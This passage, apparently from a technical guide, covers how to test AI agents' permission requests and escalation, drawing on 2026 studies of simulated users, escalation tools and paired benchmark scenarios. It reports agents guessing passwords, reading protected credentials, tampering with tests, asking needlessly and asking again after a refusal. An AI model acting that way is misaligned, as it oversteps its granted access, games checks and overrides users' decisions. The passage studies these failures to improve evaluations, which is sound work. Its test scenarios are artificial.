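The users were also simulated. GPT-5.5 played the customers in the three support areas, with instructions to reveal details only when asked. The researchers also tried the original, less guarded instructions on a smaller set of tasks. With a budget of one, the review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points with guarded users but lowered it by 2.5 points with less guarded ones. Budgets saved users' attention under both sets of instructions.

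*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave information too readily and seldom objected to mistakes, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for predicting how either will do with customers, and even a comparison should use several kinds of simulated user.

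### When an agent meets a barrier it cannot pass

Sometimes a task becomes impossible for an agent to finish without a person's help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 102 software repairs and introduced faults into the environment. Some faults needed outside help, such as source files the agent did not have permission to change. Others went away if the agent tried again. Each run had a limit of 80 steps.

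For each lasting fault, the researchers defined the evidence that should tell an agent it needs help. For locked files, the evidence was a refused edit plus either a sign that another account owned the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions. The researchers could then count what the agent did after seeing that evidence. They use the term "evidence-action gap" for the mismatch between what an agent has seen and what it does next.

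Agents could always end a run by reporting that they had not been able to verify the repair. In half of the runs, they also had a tool for escalating to a person and instructions on when to use it. These are the results for faults that needed outside help:

| | Without the escalation tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after seeing enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
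| Runs that hit the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents had enough evidence after about 7.5 steps on average in both conditions, so the tool changed what they did with that evidence. The unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and tampering with tests. All the detected ones came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The number of unsafe requests may have fallen partly because shorter runs left agents less time to make them.

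Results varied widely between models. Even with the tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 hit the limit in 25.8% of these runs, Kimi K2.5 in 13.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12.2%. The two GPT-5.6 models never hit it, with or without the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only 19.7% of runs and usually ended by reporting an unverified repair.

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen with an added program that detected the telltale errors, reminded the model of them and provided a partly completed request for help. On a new set of tasks, the escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the fault after each escalation, and the share of repairs completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The reminders made no clear difference on tasks without a fault.

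The escalation tool also led to some premature handoffs. One fault disappeared after two failed calls, yet agents escalated in ten of 816 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the ten, and the agent had not changed any code in any of them. In 14 other runs where Terra or Kimi first met the same fault while using the file editor, the agent continued. All 14 produced a repair, and eight passed the tests. A test that includes only lasting faults would miss this error and reward agents for escalating as soon as a fault appears.

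An escalation also helps little if the person can't act on it. A grading model rated 74.1% of the requests for help as sufficient. Nearly all the rest described the fault well but left out some of what the agent had already done or checked.

### Building matched tasks

A good test changes one detail of a task and checks whether the agent's response changes with it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in this way. In one pair, the agent either moves a file to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. To show why pairs matter, Pochampally also wrote a simple rule that mostly looks for risky words. The rule matched human annotators on 69.1% of all scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models tested, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs.

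For permission requests, sets of three are better, because an agent also has to respect a refusal. The programmer's branches could supply one set:

| Version | What the user has said | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Request needed | "Clean up old branches", without mentioning the server | Ask before deleting branches on the server |
| Request needless | Named the eleven branches on the server and said their owners agree | Delete them, if no rule requires a further request |
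| Request forbidden | Refused this deletion earlier, and nothing has changed | Leave them alone, don't ask again, and report what remains |

An agent that always asks gets one of the three versions right, and so does an agent that always deletes. The developer should therefore count a set as passed only if the agent handles all three correctly. Another set could pair a lasting fault with one that goes away when the agent tries again.

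The agent should have working tools during the test, because all ten models Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when only judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Wording matters too, since how often one model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points across equivalent versions of the same question.

People may also disagree about the right response. The three annotators in *DelegationBench* were unanimous on only 79 of 156 scenarios. A developer can settle some disagreements by writing down the rule the agent is supposed to follow. The developer should report the remaining cases separately.

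Test results should report missed and needless requests as separate rates. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators would have stopped, and held back in 19.4% of those where most would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 20.2% and 29.0%. A single accuracy score would hide that GPT-5.6 Sol needs to ask more often and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite perhaps less often.

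### Weighting the misses by harm

Some missed requests matter much more than others. Suppose two agents take the same test, with harm measured in units of one 30-second interruption as before:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed requests about a harm of 20 | 9 | 20 |
| Missed requests about a harm of 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Needless requests | 50 | 100 |
| Loss if users catch everything | 1,230 | 500 |
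| Loss if users catch 13.6% | About 210 | About 154 |

Agent A makes half as many mistakes of both kinds, but it is the worse agent because one of its misses is serious. The last row is lower because asking would have prevented only the harm that users catch. That reduction shouldn't apply when an agent fails to make a required request. The developer should report those failures separately and aim to eliminate them.

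Because one serious miss decides this comparison, the test needs many serious cases to give a reliable result. Serious cases will then be far more common in the test than in ordinary work, so the developer has to adjust the totals to match how often each kind of action occurs in use.

### Requests per hour and the catch rate

The same adjustment gives the number of requests a user should expect. If an agent takes 60 actions an hour, 1% of them harmful, and asks needlessly about 5% of the harmless ones, it will make about three needless requests an hour. A programmer running four such agents would get about twelve. The count should include required requests and cover all the agents one person supervises. Requests per finished task are also worth reporting, because a faster agent makes more requests an hour even if it is no more likely to ask about any given action.

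None of this shows whether people read the requests. To find out, the developer can plant test requests, first with volunteers who use the new agent for their own work, and again with consenting users a few months after release. The volunteers may catch more of the test requests than experienced users would, because they haven't used the agent for long.

The share of harmful actions stopped depends on both the agent and the user:

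share stopped = share the agent asks about × catch rate

Suppose the old agent asks about 95% of harmful actions and its users catch 14% of those, so they stop about 13% of all harmful actions. A more selective agent asks about only 80%, but its users get fewer requests and catch 40% of the harmful ones. They stop 32% of all harmful actions, although the agent would score as less safe in a test of the agent alone. If the developer randomly assigns about 45 users to each version and shows each user one planted request, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in catch rates that large.

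### Testing late in a long session

Both the agent and the user may do worse after several hours. To test the agent, the developer can give it the same matched tasks at the start of a session and again after hundreds of steps, when the software may have shortened the conversation. The forbidden version is especially useful here, because the user refuses the deletion near the beginning and the agent gets a chance to delete the branches, or a reason to ask again, long after the refusal has dropped out of its recent context.

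The developer can test the user with the early and late planted requests described above. If only the agent gets worse, it probably needs a better record of what the user has said. If only the user gets worse, a better record won't help unless it also reduces the number of requests.

### Symptoms, likely causes and remedies

Most of these symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the developer should run the matched tasks again after each change.

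| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests, nearly all approved at once | Routine actions have no rule | Narrow standing rules or a sandbox |
| Few requests, but users often reverse the agent's actions | Training rewarded finished tasks or charged too much for asking | A larger penalty for harm and credit for needed requests |
| Questions the user has already answered | Earlier answers have dropped out of context | A word-for-word record and a check before asking |
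| A second request after a refusal | The agent forgot the refusal or gains by repeating it | Refusals stored outside the conversation, and no credit for repeats |
| Long runs that end at the step limit | The agent has no accepted way to stop, or ignores it | An escalation tool, then reminders |
| Handoffs of faults that clear by themselves | The agent treats the first error as final | A retry before escalation |
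| Fewer messages, each with several decisions | The budget counts only messages | A charge for each decision, and separate requests for risky actions |
| Good judgment in tests, but few requests in use | The test asked for opinions about actions | Tests with working tools |
| A catch rate that falls during the session | Habituation | Fewer requests, and a second reviewer for serious actions |
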